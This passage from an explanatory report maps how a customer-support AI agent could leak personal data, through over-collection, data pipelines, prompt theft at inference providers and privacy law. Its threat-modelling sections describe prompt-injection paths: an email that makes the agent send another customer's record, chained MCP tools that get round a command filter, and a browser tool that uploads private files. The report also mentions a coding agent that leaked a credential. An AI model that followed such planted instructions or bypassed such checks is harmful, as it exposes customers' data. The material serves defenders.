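The carrier needs only the first two fields to correct Ana's label. A busy clerk would probably leave the rest blank to save typing. The model already has the values in its context, so it can easily fill in every field, and it may be more likely to do so if the description says that more detail will speed up the case. Biéchy and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Shayesteh and Wilson for the point that schemas can encourage over-sharing.

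Most available measurements of what tools request come from an earlier generation of tools. In late 2023 OpenAI began letting users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, whose "Actions" connected them to outside APIs. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) found that nearly half of these Actions collected at least five kinds of data and a fifth collected ten or more. Third-party Actions collected about 6% more than first-party ones. These counts do not show that the data was unnecessary, since booking a delivery can easily require five details. But one GPT requested users' raw login credentials, with OAuth as the stated reason, although OAuth does not normally require them.

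*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) studied the outside services used by 5,498 apps and judged that 29.27% of them collected more sensitive data than they needed. Lesser-known services accounted for most of the over-collection, while the most widely used ones over-collected no more than three types of data each. A company that connects its agent to a small supplier's tool therefore has more reason to examine the tool's schema, though it may have less information about the supplier.

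*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) also found GPTs that requested data unrelated to their functions. The study used a language model to analyse 1,568 API schemas and determine which data each service needed, so its findings depend partly on that model's judgement. These studies examined tools for ChatGPT, and today's MCP servers may request more or less data, but in both cases the tool's developer decides which arguments to show the model.

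### How well do the tests reflect real work?

Every case in PrivacyPeek includes data the agent should not collect, often right beside the data it needs. Such cases may be less common at a real support desk, so a rate of 52% does not mean that an agent would over-collect in half of its daily work.

ToolPrivacyBench offers some evidence that invented tasks raise the rate of over-sharing. Besides writing their own tasks, Hu and colleagues adapted 1,000 from existing tests of tool use. All nine models over-shared less on the adapted tasks, with GPT-5.5's rate falling from 18.4% to 10.2%. Most of the models also completed fewer of these tasks, which may have reduced their sharing. The researchers had added private facts and free-text fields to the adapted tasks too, so even the lower rate does not describe ordinary business traffic.

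Small differences in the test setup can also change the results. Yang and colleagues reported an escalation rate of 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% when they reran the same scenarios. In the rerun, the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the test before it could escalate. A difference of a few points between models is therefore weak evidence that one escalates less than the other.

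Agents in real systems could also over-collect more than they do in the tests. PrivacyPeek always gives the agent a way to request only what it needs, but many business tools do not. An agent connected to the shop's read_customer would over-collect every time it looked up a flat number, even if the model was careful.

A company might also object that extra context improves service. Ana asked only where her order was, but the most useful part of the reply, the missing flat number, came from her customer record. PrivacyPeek's rule excludes data that merely adds context, so a strict reviewer could count reading that record as over-collection.

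*SPILLage* found that removing irrelevant data from what an agent received raised task success by up to 17.9%, in 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay with OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o3. This weakens the case for giving an agent everything in the hope that some of it will help. But it doesn't resolve cases like Ana's, where the extra record was relevant and the agent could only learn that by reading it.

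Deciding what data a task needs is therefore partly a matter of judgement, though people can apply a clear rule fairly consistently. Hu and colleagues had two annotators independently relabel almost 22,000 pairs of facts and tools, and the annotators agreed on 93% of them. Both followed the same guidelines, which resolved unclear cases in favour of sharing less. The shop's privacy manager and customer satisfaction manager might agree less often.

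Zhang and colleagues set PrivacyPeek's scopes themselves. For real systems, they recommend that the person responsible for the work set the scope with a privacy reviewer or another expert, rather than leave it to the agent alone. The shop would have to decide in advance whether an agent asked about a late parcel may also find out why it is late.

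## What do automated customer-data pipelines collect, and what does the law allow?

When Ana wrote about her parcel, the agent could take too much of her data only because the shop's CRM already held far more than the agent needed. The extra data came from a customer-data pipeline, the automated chain that captures, joins, stores and passes on data about customers. The pipeline keeps copying her data after the agent has answered her.

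### From a web form to a customer profile

Ana entered her name, address and email in a shop's form because the shop needed them to deliver her order. She also entered her date of birth, which the shop wanted for birthday discounts. Every system that receives her record, including the agent, now receives her date of birth too.

Page tracking collects data that customers never type. A script on the shop's pages records which products Ana looked at, and if an advertising company supplied the script, that company usually receives the same data. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tracking has spread to conversational AI services, where it sends prompts, conversation titles and links to conversations to third parties that make their money from advertising. A shop that put its usual script on its chat page might disclose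 what its customers complain about.

Chat logs and call recordings capture whatever the customer mentions. Someone explaining why a late parcel matters may bring up an illness, and a caller may read out a card number. Some customers paste in passwords, which the Drift attacker searched for in stolen support cases. The shop's support staff, the supplier of the phone system and any company that transcribes the calls can all access this material.

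The pipeline then matches records by email address, phone number or device and joins them into one profile. Before this step, the delivery team could see addresses and the marketing team could see browsing histories. Afterwards, anyone who can open the profile sees both, and the combination can reveal something that neither showed alone, such as a pregnancy. If two people share a phone number, the pipeline may also file one person's purchases under the other's name.

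Many companies also buy data to fill gaps in their profiles, a step called enrichment. A data broker might supply an estimate of Ana's income or the size of her household, information she never gave the shop and may not know it has. To look her up, the shop usually has to send the broker her email address, so the broker learns that she shops there.

### The copies an agent adds

An agent often searches past support cases through an index, which stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Lahjouji and Colaco describe three ways such an index can expose private text: the agent puts the passages it finds into its context, an attacker may be able to reconstruct text from the embeddings, and the scores that rank the results can reveal whether a particular document is in the collection. The company that hosts the index can access everything in it. If Ana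 asks the shop to delete her data, her old complaint will stay in the index unless the pipeline passes the deletion on to it.

Some agents also keep a memory between tasks. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection agency, describes a customer-service agent that remembers how it handled one complaint so that it can handle the next one better. If the memory includes the first customer's personal data, the agent processes that data again each time it helps somebody else. The shop agent might usefully remember that parcels to a certain building need a flat number, but it doesn't need Ana's name for that. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that what an agent stores in one session can be shown to a different user in another.

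The AEPD treats logs as both a privacy safeguard and a risk. They let a company trace what an agent did with personal data. But if a shop uses one model for customer service, hiring and accounts, the model's log collects prompts from all three, and the log's administrators can read about customers, applicants and employees in one place.

Other copies leave the company. The model has no memory between calls, so the host sends it the whole context each time it writes. For Ana, the host sends six requests, one for each of the five tool calls and one for the final reply. Her email is in the last five requests and her customer record is in the last two. Unless the shop runs the model itself, the requests go to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. They may also pass through the agent's vendor and a router, a service that forwards requests to one of many providers. Kochar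 and colleagues point out that routers can inspect the prompts and tool data they forward. In their example of an agent booking a trip, the traveller's name and dates reach a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system, but the traveller typically knows only about the agent they spoke to.

### The shop's data in numbers

Suppose the shop holds 200,000 profiles of 40 fields each. Its agent handles 500 cases a day, and each case needs six fields.

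| What the agent can read | Field values |
|---|---|
| Every field of every profile | 8,000,000 |
| Six fields of every profile | 1,200,000 |
| Every field for the day's 500 customers | 20,000 |
| Six fields for the day's 500 customers | 3,000 |

A shared key to the CRM exposes the values in the first row, about 2,700 times as many as the agent uses in a day (the last row). Even if every message came from a different customer, the agent would need 1,095,000 values in a year, less than 14% of what the key exposes.

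Some of this gap is unavoidable because the shop cannot know in the morning which 500 customers will write. Even without knowing that, it could leave out the 34 fields that a delivery question doesn't need, which would remove 85% of the exposure (second row). Counting fields is a crude measure, though, because a date of birth is worth more to a thief than a newsletter preference.

Retention makes a similar difference. At 500 transcripts a day, the shop would accumulate about 547,500 in three years, but it would never hold more than 15,000 if it deleted each one after 30 days. If each transcript includes the full record that read_customer returned, three years of transcripts contain 21.9 million field values, nearly three times as many as the customer database, although many would be repeats. A thief could find much of the CRM's contents in the transcripts without ever getting into the CRM.

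### Prompts stolen from inference providers

Companies that send customer data to an inference provider often rely on a promise called Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. These companies have no easy way to check that the provider keeps the promise. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the industrial security company Dragos planted canary tokens in two million prompts for a test it published in November 2026. A canary token is a secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it reveals that someone has read the text containing it. Dragos used unique web addresses and fake keys to Amazon's cloud.

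Attackers broke into three providers, none of which knew until researchers told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker took every one of the couple of hundred keys that the researchers sent to the provider during a few short windows in late October. Some of those keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it arrived. A promise to delete prompts after processing offers no protection against that. Some of the stolen requests carried the zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag.

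The thief tried some keys within hours and searched the decoy accounts for more secrets. On 1 November the same attacker checked which keys still worked using ARTEX, the attack framework used in the WorkOS intrusion. The researchers' prompts travelled alongside those of real customers, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the customers' prompts too.

Prompts also leaked without anyone hacking a system. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, logged the requests and read them. One seller, using a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. One of the keys he tested had reached the marketplace through a router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there.

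A Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name fetched the planted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. Some of those prompts had gone to American companies that host the lab's models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the developer MiniMax later attributed similar behaviour on its own systems to a security monitor. MiniMax said on 24 November that the monitor had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them. It said it had found no sign that other content leaked, but even by its account, a security log kept part of requests whose senders had asked for nothing to be kept.

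Together AI, another provider, had stored samples of customers' prompts for software testing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company's AI coding agent published a credential for the private store, and an intruder downloaded the samples, including five decoy keys. Together AI said it had been authorised to collect the samples, but keeping this second copy of the prompts made the leak possible.

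The router OpenRouter responded by dropping three providers and withdrawing zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer specific models. OpenRouter says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Some of the 125 endpoints lost ZDR status only as a precaution, so the total is not a count of violations.

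Dragos sells security products, but OpenRouter's response and the providers' own notices support its main findings. Dragos's method probably misses some thefts, because a canary reveals a reader only when that reader uses it. Someone who copied Ana's address from a prompt without using a canary would go undetected. Dragos says sending data directly to the company that provides the service exposes it least, but it also recorded large American providers returning to open planted addresses. A ZDR promise has some value, since a provider that honors it has no archive to lose, but it binds only the company that made it, and a request may pass through several others.

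### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits collection in four provisions that matter to the shop:

| Article | Rule | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(b), purpose limitation | Collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and do not use it in ways incompatible with them | An address given for delivery is not available for every other use |
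| 5(1)(c), data minimisation | Data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purposes require | Finding a parcel does not require a date of birth |
| 5(1)(e), storage limitation | Keep data in a form that identifies people no longer than the purposes require | Keeping transcripts for three years needs a reason |
| 25, protection by design and by default | Build these principles into the system, and by default process only what each specific purpose requires | A tool should not return 40 fields simply because that was its first setting |

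Article 25 applies to how much data a company collects, how far it processes the data, how long it stores it and who can access it, so it covers the shop's shared key as well as its web form.

Under these rules, whether data is necessary depends on the purpose, so the company's wording of that purpose matters. An agent meant to report the status of orders does not need Ana's address, but one meant to resolve delivery problems does, and the word "adequate" supports reading it. European regulators said in a 2013 opinion that a purpose as vague as improving users' experience is usually not specific enough, so a company probably cannot justify everything with a purpose such as "improving our services". Consent does not remove the limit either, because Article 5 applies whatever the legal basis.

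The regulation does not set a fixed retention period. Tax law may require the shop to keep Ana's invoice for years, but that does not justify keeping the conversation about her flat number. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for breaching Article 25 are half as large.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and make it simpler to train AI on personal data. Ströbele Romero (2026)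 reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that campaigners call the training provision a blanket permission, and that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text, and an article dated 17 November in netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus* describes the changes as planned. Until they are law, the shop has to follow the four provisions as they stand.

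### When a vendor supplies the agent

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor processes it on the controller's behalf. If the shop rents its agent, the shop is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor. Any inference provider the vendor uses is then a sub-processor. Article 28 requires a contract that limits the vendor to the shop's documented instructions, requires the shop's authorisation for sub-processors, and makes the vendor delete or return the data when the service ends.

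The roles can differ from one tool call to the next. In an example from the AEPD, an agent asks a car rental agency for an employee's billing information, and both companies are controllers. The shop's carrier is probably a controller too, since it uses Ana's address in its own delivery business. A service that receives no personal data and cannot link a request to anyone has no role under the GDPR.

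A vendor that trains its own model on the shop's transcripts is using them for its own purpose, so under Article 28(10) it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The AEPD accepts that such further uses may be lawful, but it expects the shop to look into them. It wants controllers to document each data flow and each recipient's role. Where the effect on people could be serious, it also wants evidence beyond the contract, such as tests or reports of incidents at other customers, and the ZDR failures support that advice.

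### The Spanish and UK regulators on agents

The AEPD does not regard using an agent as unlawful or as new processing in itself. If an agent takes over travel bookings from a clerk and consults the same services, the company processes the same data as before. The guide illustrates data minimisation with a company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list, which would mean processing every guest's data, or ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD observes that a human clerk would face the same choice, and that the outcome depends on how the company designed the task.

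The guide is stricter about what happens afterwards. Companies must tell people about new recipients of their data and changed storage periods, and must be able to find, correct and erase personal data in the agent's memory and logs. The AEPD advises that a component serving several purposes, such as a shared model, should not log the content of prompts, so that each department keeps its own records under its own rules.

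The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2026), said in January that it would monitor agents throughout the year and work with developers and deployers to help them understand what the law requires. The accompanying report sets out the ICO's early thinking, and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the ICO explicitly says the report is not guidance. The ICO lists risks that include companies defining purposes too broadly so that an agent can take on open-ended tasks, and agents processing data beyond what an instruction requires. It also gives agents "connected to databases not needed for their tasks" as an example of poor implementation.

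The new risks the ICO identifies include the difficulty of working out who is the controller and who is the processor when vendors are involved. The AEPD goes through the possibilities case by case. Both hold the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for complying with data protection law.

### California and Maryland

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the state. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, the factors include what a consumer would reasonably expect and the minimum information needed to achieve the purpose. The business must also tell consumers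 how long it keeps each category of information, or how it determines that period.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing since April 2026. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain "a specific product or service requested by the consumer". The act allows companies to collect sensitive data, such as health information, only when strictly necessary, and bans its sale.

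California law measures data collection against the company's purpose, while Maryland law measures it against what the customer requested. The shop could tell Californians that it collects dates of birth for birthday discounts and then argue that the collection is proportionate to that purpose. In Maryland, it would have to show that the customer had asked for something that requires a date of birth, and buying shoes doesn't require one. Maryland's attorney general enforces the act, and individual customers cannot sue under it.

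### Enforcement and lawsuits

In 2020 the French regulator CNIL fined the online shoe seller Spartoo €250,000 for collecting and keeping too much customer data. The company recorded every customer service call to train staff, although the trainer listened to only one recording per employee per week. It also recorded the bank details of people who ordered by phone, and kept data on millions of customers who had not logged in for years. An AI agent that stores all its conversations "for quality purposes" may likewise keep more of them than anyone uses.

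The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on both form fields and joined profiles. In January 2025 it held that the French railway's ticket seller did not need to know whether a customer was "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell a ticket, since it could use a neutral greeting. In *Schrems v Meta*, in October 2024, it held that a social network may not target advertising with all the personal data it has gathered, without any limit on time or type of data. A shop that combines all its customer data into one permanent marketing profile would have difficulty complying with that ruling.

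Two California privacy cases in 2025 ended in a fine and a settlement, both small sums for large companies. In March the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because it demanded more information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data. In July the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles that suggested a reader's diagnosis.

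Private lawsuits may worry companies more. California's 1967 wiretap law lets people claim $5,000 for each violation if an outsider listens to a call without the consent of everyone on it. A company is a party to its own customer calls, so plaintiffs have sued the suppliers of AI call assistants. The suppliers argue that they are just the company's tool, like a tape recorder. Some judges accept this unless the supplier uses the recordings for itself, while others treat the supplier as an outsider if it could do so, even if it doesn't.

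In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon and other companies sued over Google's call-centre AI, which transcribed calls and made suggestions to staff. Google pointed to terms that barred it from training models on the calls without its clients' permission. In February 2025 the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a woman who phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza gave her name, address and card details to ConverseNow's AI assistant. In August 2025 another judge of the same court let her wiretapping claim go forward, relying on allegations that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own products.

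Neither ruling found that a supplier had broken the law, because both assessed only the complaints, whose factual claims a judge must assume are true at that stage. The rulings still matter to a shop choosing a vendor. Under the reasoning in *Ambriz*, a contract that forbids training may not protect the vendor if its systems are capable of it. A more direct defence is to tell callers at the start that an outside company's AI is processing the call and to get their consent.

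### Why companies collect broadly

A fuller record can improve service, as companies argue and Ana's missing flat number shows. But her address can be one of the six fields the agent needs for a delivery case. The argument does not justify collecting her estimated income, and the railway's ticket seller lost when it argued that personalised messages justified requiring customers' titles.

A second argument for keeping everything is that nobody can tell in advance which data will help improve an agent. Rare cases are often the most instructive, and a company that deletes its transcripts after 30 days may lose the only example of a fault. But this is a better reason to keep some conversations, chosen for a specific purpose, than to keep all of them. Spartoo's trainer needed only a handful of recordings. Together AI's leak shows that test samples need a deletion date too.

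Companies also point out that customers agreed to the collection. Kochar and colleagues answer that people click through consent requests out of habit and cannot weigh the practices of every company they deal with, particularly when the harm appears only after someone has combined the data. They propose judging whether data is necessary by the task the user authorised rather than by a purpose the company wrote, a test close to Maryland's rule. They acknowledge that this would be hard to apply to agents, because a request in ordinary language does not specify the data it requires.

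The case for keeping logs is stronger. Companies affected by the Drift theft could work out what the attacker had taken because Salesforce's logs recorded the queries. A shop that deleted everything after a day could not tell Ana whether a thief had read her record. The AEPD agrees that companies need such logs, but wants them to contain only what traceability and security require, and to expire. A log entry showing that the agent opened customer 311's address at 10.14 would be enough to warn her, without storing the address a second time.

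## How is an agent's attack surface mapped?

The shop's logs can show what its agent has done. Before an attack, the shop needs to know what someone could get the agent to do, and it can find out by tracing every route along which customer data might reach an outsider. Security engineers call this threat modelling and have long done it for ordinary software. For an agent, the work goes in this order:

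1. List every agent, its tools, its tokens and the person responsible for each, including agents that nobody approved.
2. Compare what each token permits with what the agent's work uses.
3. Draw the data flows and the trust boundaries they cross.
4. Label each tool that reads private data, brings in outsiders' text or can send data out.
5. Search for paths that join all three.
6. Rank the paths by the data they reach and how easily an attacker can get in.
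7. Test the worst ones.

### The inventory

Companies often don't know which agents they have. When the security non-profit OWASP (2025) launched its list of risks for agents, Keren Katz, one of the list's leaders, said companies were already exposed to attacks on agents, "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments". Katz works for a security company, but past breaches support her point. The attacker at Klue and the researchers at McHire both got in with credentials left over from tests.

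An employee may have connected a trial assistant to the CRM without telling anyone. The CRM's list of connected applications would show it, and payments to AI suppliers might too. The shop should also search its configuration files, because companies often leave keys there for convenience, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *ATLAS* also describes how attackers look for what triggers an agent, such as an incoming email or a new document, so the inventory should list each agent's triggers.

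The shop's finished inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Credential | What the credential permits | What the work uses | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_customer | CRM token | All 40 fields of every customer | Six fields | Sales manager |
| read_orders | CRM token | Every order | Orders that customers ask about | Sales manager |
| read_inbox | Mailbox token | Reading, sending and deleting in every folder | Reading the support folder | Support manager |
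| send_email | Mailbox token | The same | Replies to customers | Support manager |
| fetch_web | None | Any address the shop's network can reach | Three carriers' tracking pages | None on record |

An attacker who steals a token can do everything in the third column, while one who plants text can do only what the tools allow. For example, the mailbox token permits deleting messages, but none of the five tools can delete them.

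Logs can help fill in the fourth column, but someone who knows the work has to decide what the agent needs. A permission that went unused for three months may be necessary for returns after Christmas. An agent that reads more data than it needs also makes its permissions look necessary, because a log of read_customer would show all 40 fields in use every day.

### Data flows and labels

On the shop's diagram, arrows run from the mailbox, the web and the CRM into the model's context, and from the context out to email and the web. Two more arrows, to the inference provider and to the logs, are easy to forget because data reaches both without a tool call.

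The arrows determine the labels, but three labels may be too few. The Frontier Model Forum says a tool's risk depends on what data it can access, whether it can communicate outside set boundaries, and what it can change. A tool that issues refunds should therefore have its own label.

Some tools that change records are also outward channels. MITRE lists updating CRM records and editing documents among the ways to get data out through an agent. This works when the attacker can read the changed record or document. For example, if the shop let customers view their support tickets online, a tool that added notes to tickets could leak data.

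### Eight paths through the shop agent

A leak through planted text needs an entry tool, a private source and an outward channel. The shop agent can take in outsiders' text through read_inbox or fetch_web, read private data with read_customer or read_orders, and send it out with send_email or fetch_web. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths:

| Entry | Private source | Way out | Still open without fetch_web? |
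|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | read_customer | send_email | Yes |
| read_inbox | read_customer | fetch_web | No |
| read_inbox | read_orders | send_email | Yes |
| read_inbox | read_orders | fetch_web | No |
| fetch_web | read_customer | send_email | No |
| fetch_web | read_customer | fetch_web | No |
| fetch_web | read_orders | send_email | No |
| fetch_web | read_orders | fetch_web | No |

Removing fetch_web leaves two paths, while removing any other tool leaves four. But without fetch_web, the agent could not read the carrier's page, so it could not have told Ana why her parcel was stuck.

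The count includes the mailbox only as an entrance, but the mailbox also holds other customers' messages. Also counting it as a third private source would give 12 paths, or three without fetch_web.

One new tool can add many paths. Suppose the shop connects a carrier's tool that returns text written by the carrier and accepts free-text notes. The tool is both an entrance and a way out, so the number of paths rises from 8 to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18.

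Multiplying works here because all the tools share one context. If the shop had several agents, it would first have to find out which ones pass text to each other.

### Ranking and testing

Anyone can email the shop, so the four paths that start in the mailbox are the easiest to enter. To use fetch_web instead, an attacker has to make the agent open a page they control, which is harder if it opens only carriers' sites. A customer record contains more data than an order, so the worst paths run from read_inbox through read_customer. The two exits, email and web request, are about equally bad, though a web request may be harder for staff to notice because an email leaves a copy in the sent folder.

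The ranking should also include routes that bypass the model. A CRM token is harder to get than an email address, but a stolen one gives access to all 200,000 profiles at once. An MCP server that accepts unauthenticated requests would expose the same data with almost no effort from the attacker, so it belongs at the top.

MITRE labels each technique Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Realized means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident. Sending data out through an agent's tools is Realized, hiding commands in a tool's description is Demonstrated, and hiding them in a tool's replies is only Feasible. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe a new filter that lets defenders sort techniques by these labels. The labels are weak evidence of how difficult a technique is, because attackers may not have needed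 an easy one yet.

To test the worst path, the shop could set up a copy of its agent with invented customers and email it an instruction to include customer 311's phone number in the reply. The tester should check the arguments of every tool call as well as the reply. The Frontier Model Forum suggests the same kind of isolated test for tools from outside a vetted directory before they get access to real data.

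### Why limiting the recipient is not enough

Without fetch_web, the agent can send data out only by email. The shop might let it email only the customer whose case is open, so that planted text could not make it send Ana's record to an address the attacker chose.

But the attacker may be the customer in the case, as with replies limited to the sender. If Carl writes about his own parcel and adds an instruction to look up customer 311, the rule allows the agent to email Ana's data to him.

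The shop also has to tie record access to the same case. While the agent works on Carl's email, read_customer and read_orders should return only Carl's records. Either rule alone leaves a gap:

| Rules in force | What Carl's text could achieve |
|---|---|
| Neither | Any customer's record goes to any address |
| Email only to the case's customer | Any customer's record goes to Carl, in a case he opened |
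| Records only of the case's customer | Ana's record goes to any address, if her email includes text from Carl |
| Both | Carl receives his own record |

The servers behind the tools have to enforce both rules, using a case identity that neither the email nor the model can change. The mailbox needs the same limit, or Carl could ask for Ana's old messages instead of her record. If he forges Ana's address, the case will be tied to her, but the reply will also go to her as long as the shop sends it to the address on file.

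### Chains of tools in public MCP servers

A person can map five tools by hand. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the mapping for thousands of MCP servers. Their program, SCAN-MCP, reads a server's source code, checks each tool for flaws, then draws a graph of how the tools could work together.

For every ordered pair of tools, a language model judges whether the first tool's output or a side effect could feed the second or set up something it needs. Fixed rules then keep only paths that start with a tool that takes untrusted input, end with one that can affect the server or reach the network, pass data along at least once, and include at most four tools. A language model then writes a proposed attack for each remaining path, and the program reports it as a finding.

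On one server, the execute_command tool refuses dangerous commands, and the write_file tool saves text to disk. An attacker can write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file with execute_command, which checks only the text of the command it receives. On another server, a browser tool opens an attacker's page, clicks its upload button and sends a private file from the user's computer. The vendor of a widely used browser server first said this was outside its security scope, but patched it about two weeks later.

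Zha and colleagues collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. The researchers then randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tested all of their 150 findings on isolated machines. They confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. When they ran only the last tool of each confirmed chain, none of the 19 attacks worked, so testing those tools one at a time would have missed the attacks. Three existing scanners that examine tools individually reported no chains in the sample.

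These figures do not show how common vulnerabilities are. Most of the findings are unconfirmed, and several can describe the same defect, so the average of nearly three findings per server is not a count of flaws. The 31% is a share of the program's reports, so it would fall if the program became better at finding flaws in single tools. SCAN-MCP also misses real flaws. With its filters off, the researchers confirmed 44 more findings, though it also raised far more false alarms.

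Nine of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain, which is the closest figure to a prevalence rate. The true number in the sample could be higher. The sample came from public code collected between April and July 2025, so the figure may not apply to the servers companies run now. The sample also produced no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection.

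SCAN-MCP would find none of the shop's eight paths because it examines one server at a time. The shop's CRM server has only read_customer and read_orders, and the tools that bring in text and send it out connect to the agent separately.

### Personal data on ordinary paths

An agent can also over-share data without an attacker, in which case a path needs only a private source and an outward channel. The shop agent has four such paths. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds and tests such paths.

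AgentRaft first links tools whose output could serve as another tool's input. It then writes ordinary requests that lead the agent along each path, such as a request to email an auditor the date and amount from a payment record that also contains a card number. The program compares what the agent sends with what the request called for:

```
over-exposed fields = fields sent from the record
                      − fields the user asked to send
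                      − fields the task cannot do without
```

Three language models vote on whether the task could be completed without a given field. Lin and colleagues ran five existing agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with the same underlying model and tools. They found over-exposure on 759 of 2,337 paths (32%). A path counted if any of its five requests caused over-exposure, so the rate for individual runs was lower, at 26%. In those runs, 80% of the fields the agents sent were surplus.

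The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Code over-exposed data in 12% of its runs and Codex in 34%. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 36% for office collaboration, which is the closest match to the shop's work, and 5% for data analysis.

These rates do not predict what the shop would see, because the researchers deliberately mixed sensitive details into the simulated files and used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for the comparison. The program also makes some mistakes. In a separate check on four agents the researchers had built, people confirmed 295 of the 319 paths it reported.

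A graph of the tools makes testing more efficient. On one of those agents, 150 requests based on the graph uncovered 75 of 76 known problem paths, while 150 requests written without it uncovered nine. The comparison favours AgentRaft because it had already found those 76 paths.

To map possible attacks, the shop should keep its simpler count of every combination. AgentRaft links two tools only if one's output makes sense as the other's input. A customer record makes little sense as a web address, so AgentRaft might leave out the path from read_customer to fetch_web. But an attacker can still plant text that instructs the model to put Ana's phone number into a web address.

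### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST add

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten kinds of risk: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. It links most of them to a known incident or demonstration, such as EchoLeak for hijacked goals. The shop can use the list to find things its table of five tools leaves out, such as what the agent remembers between cases.

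The categories overlap, so they are less useful for counting risks. Carl's email, for example, counts as both goal hijacking and tool misuse under the short definitions in the slide presentation *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The list also has no separate entry for an agent that over-shares during an ordinary task, so a team that worked through only the ten headings could miss the problem AgentRaft measures.

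MITRE's catalogue is more useful for writing tests because it breaks attacks into steps. Carl's attack involves three techniques: planting a prompt through a public-facing application, collecting data through the agent's tools and sending it out in a tool call. The catalogue also describes how attackers map the attack surface themselves, for instance by asking an agent "What tools do you have access to?", so the shop should assume that Carl knows about send_email.

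MITRE (2026) has also used the catalogue to analyse attacks on OpenClaw, looking for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The shop can look for chokepoints among its own tools. The obvious one is fetch_web, which is on six of the eight paths.

NIST's work mainly concerns the controls a company should have in place. The agency is preparing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from a general baseline. An overlay for agents would give the shop a list of controls to check along each path. NIST plans one for single agents and one for systems of several agents, but has so far released an outline only for predictive AI. It renamed the project's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* in October 2026, after an executive order told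 US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Credentials matter for the inventory, and in September NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. It has also begun a series of posts on agents' identities. In that series, Fisher (2026) argues in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) discusses in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* how to design the systems that manage those identities.

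### What a map misses

A map can be out of date within a day, because agents may load new tools from other companies while they run. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRaft's graph may need to be rechecked often when tools change. The shop could block each new tool until someone has labelled it, but that would not catch a tool like postmark-mcp, which began copying emails to its developer after an update. That update would not have changed the tools, labels or paths on the shop's map.

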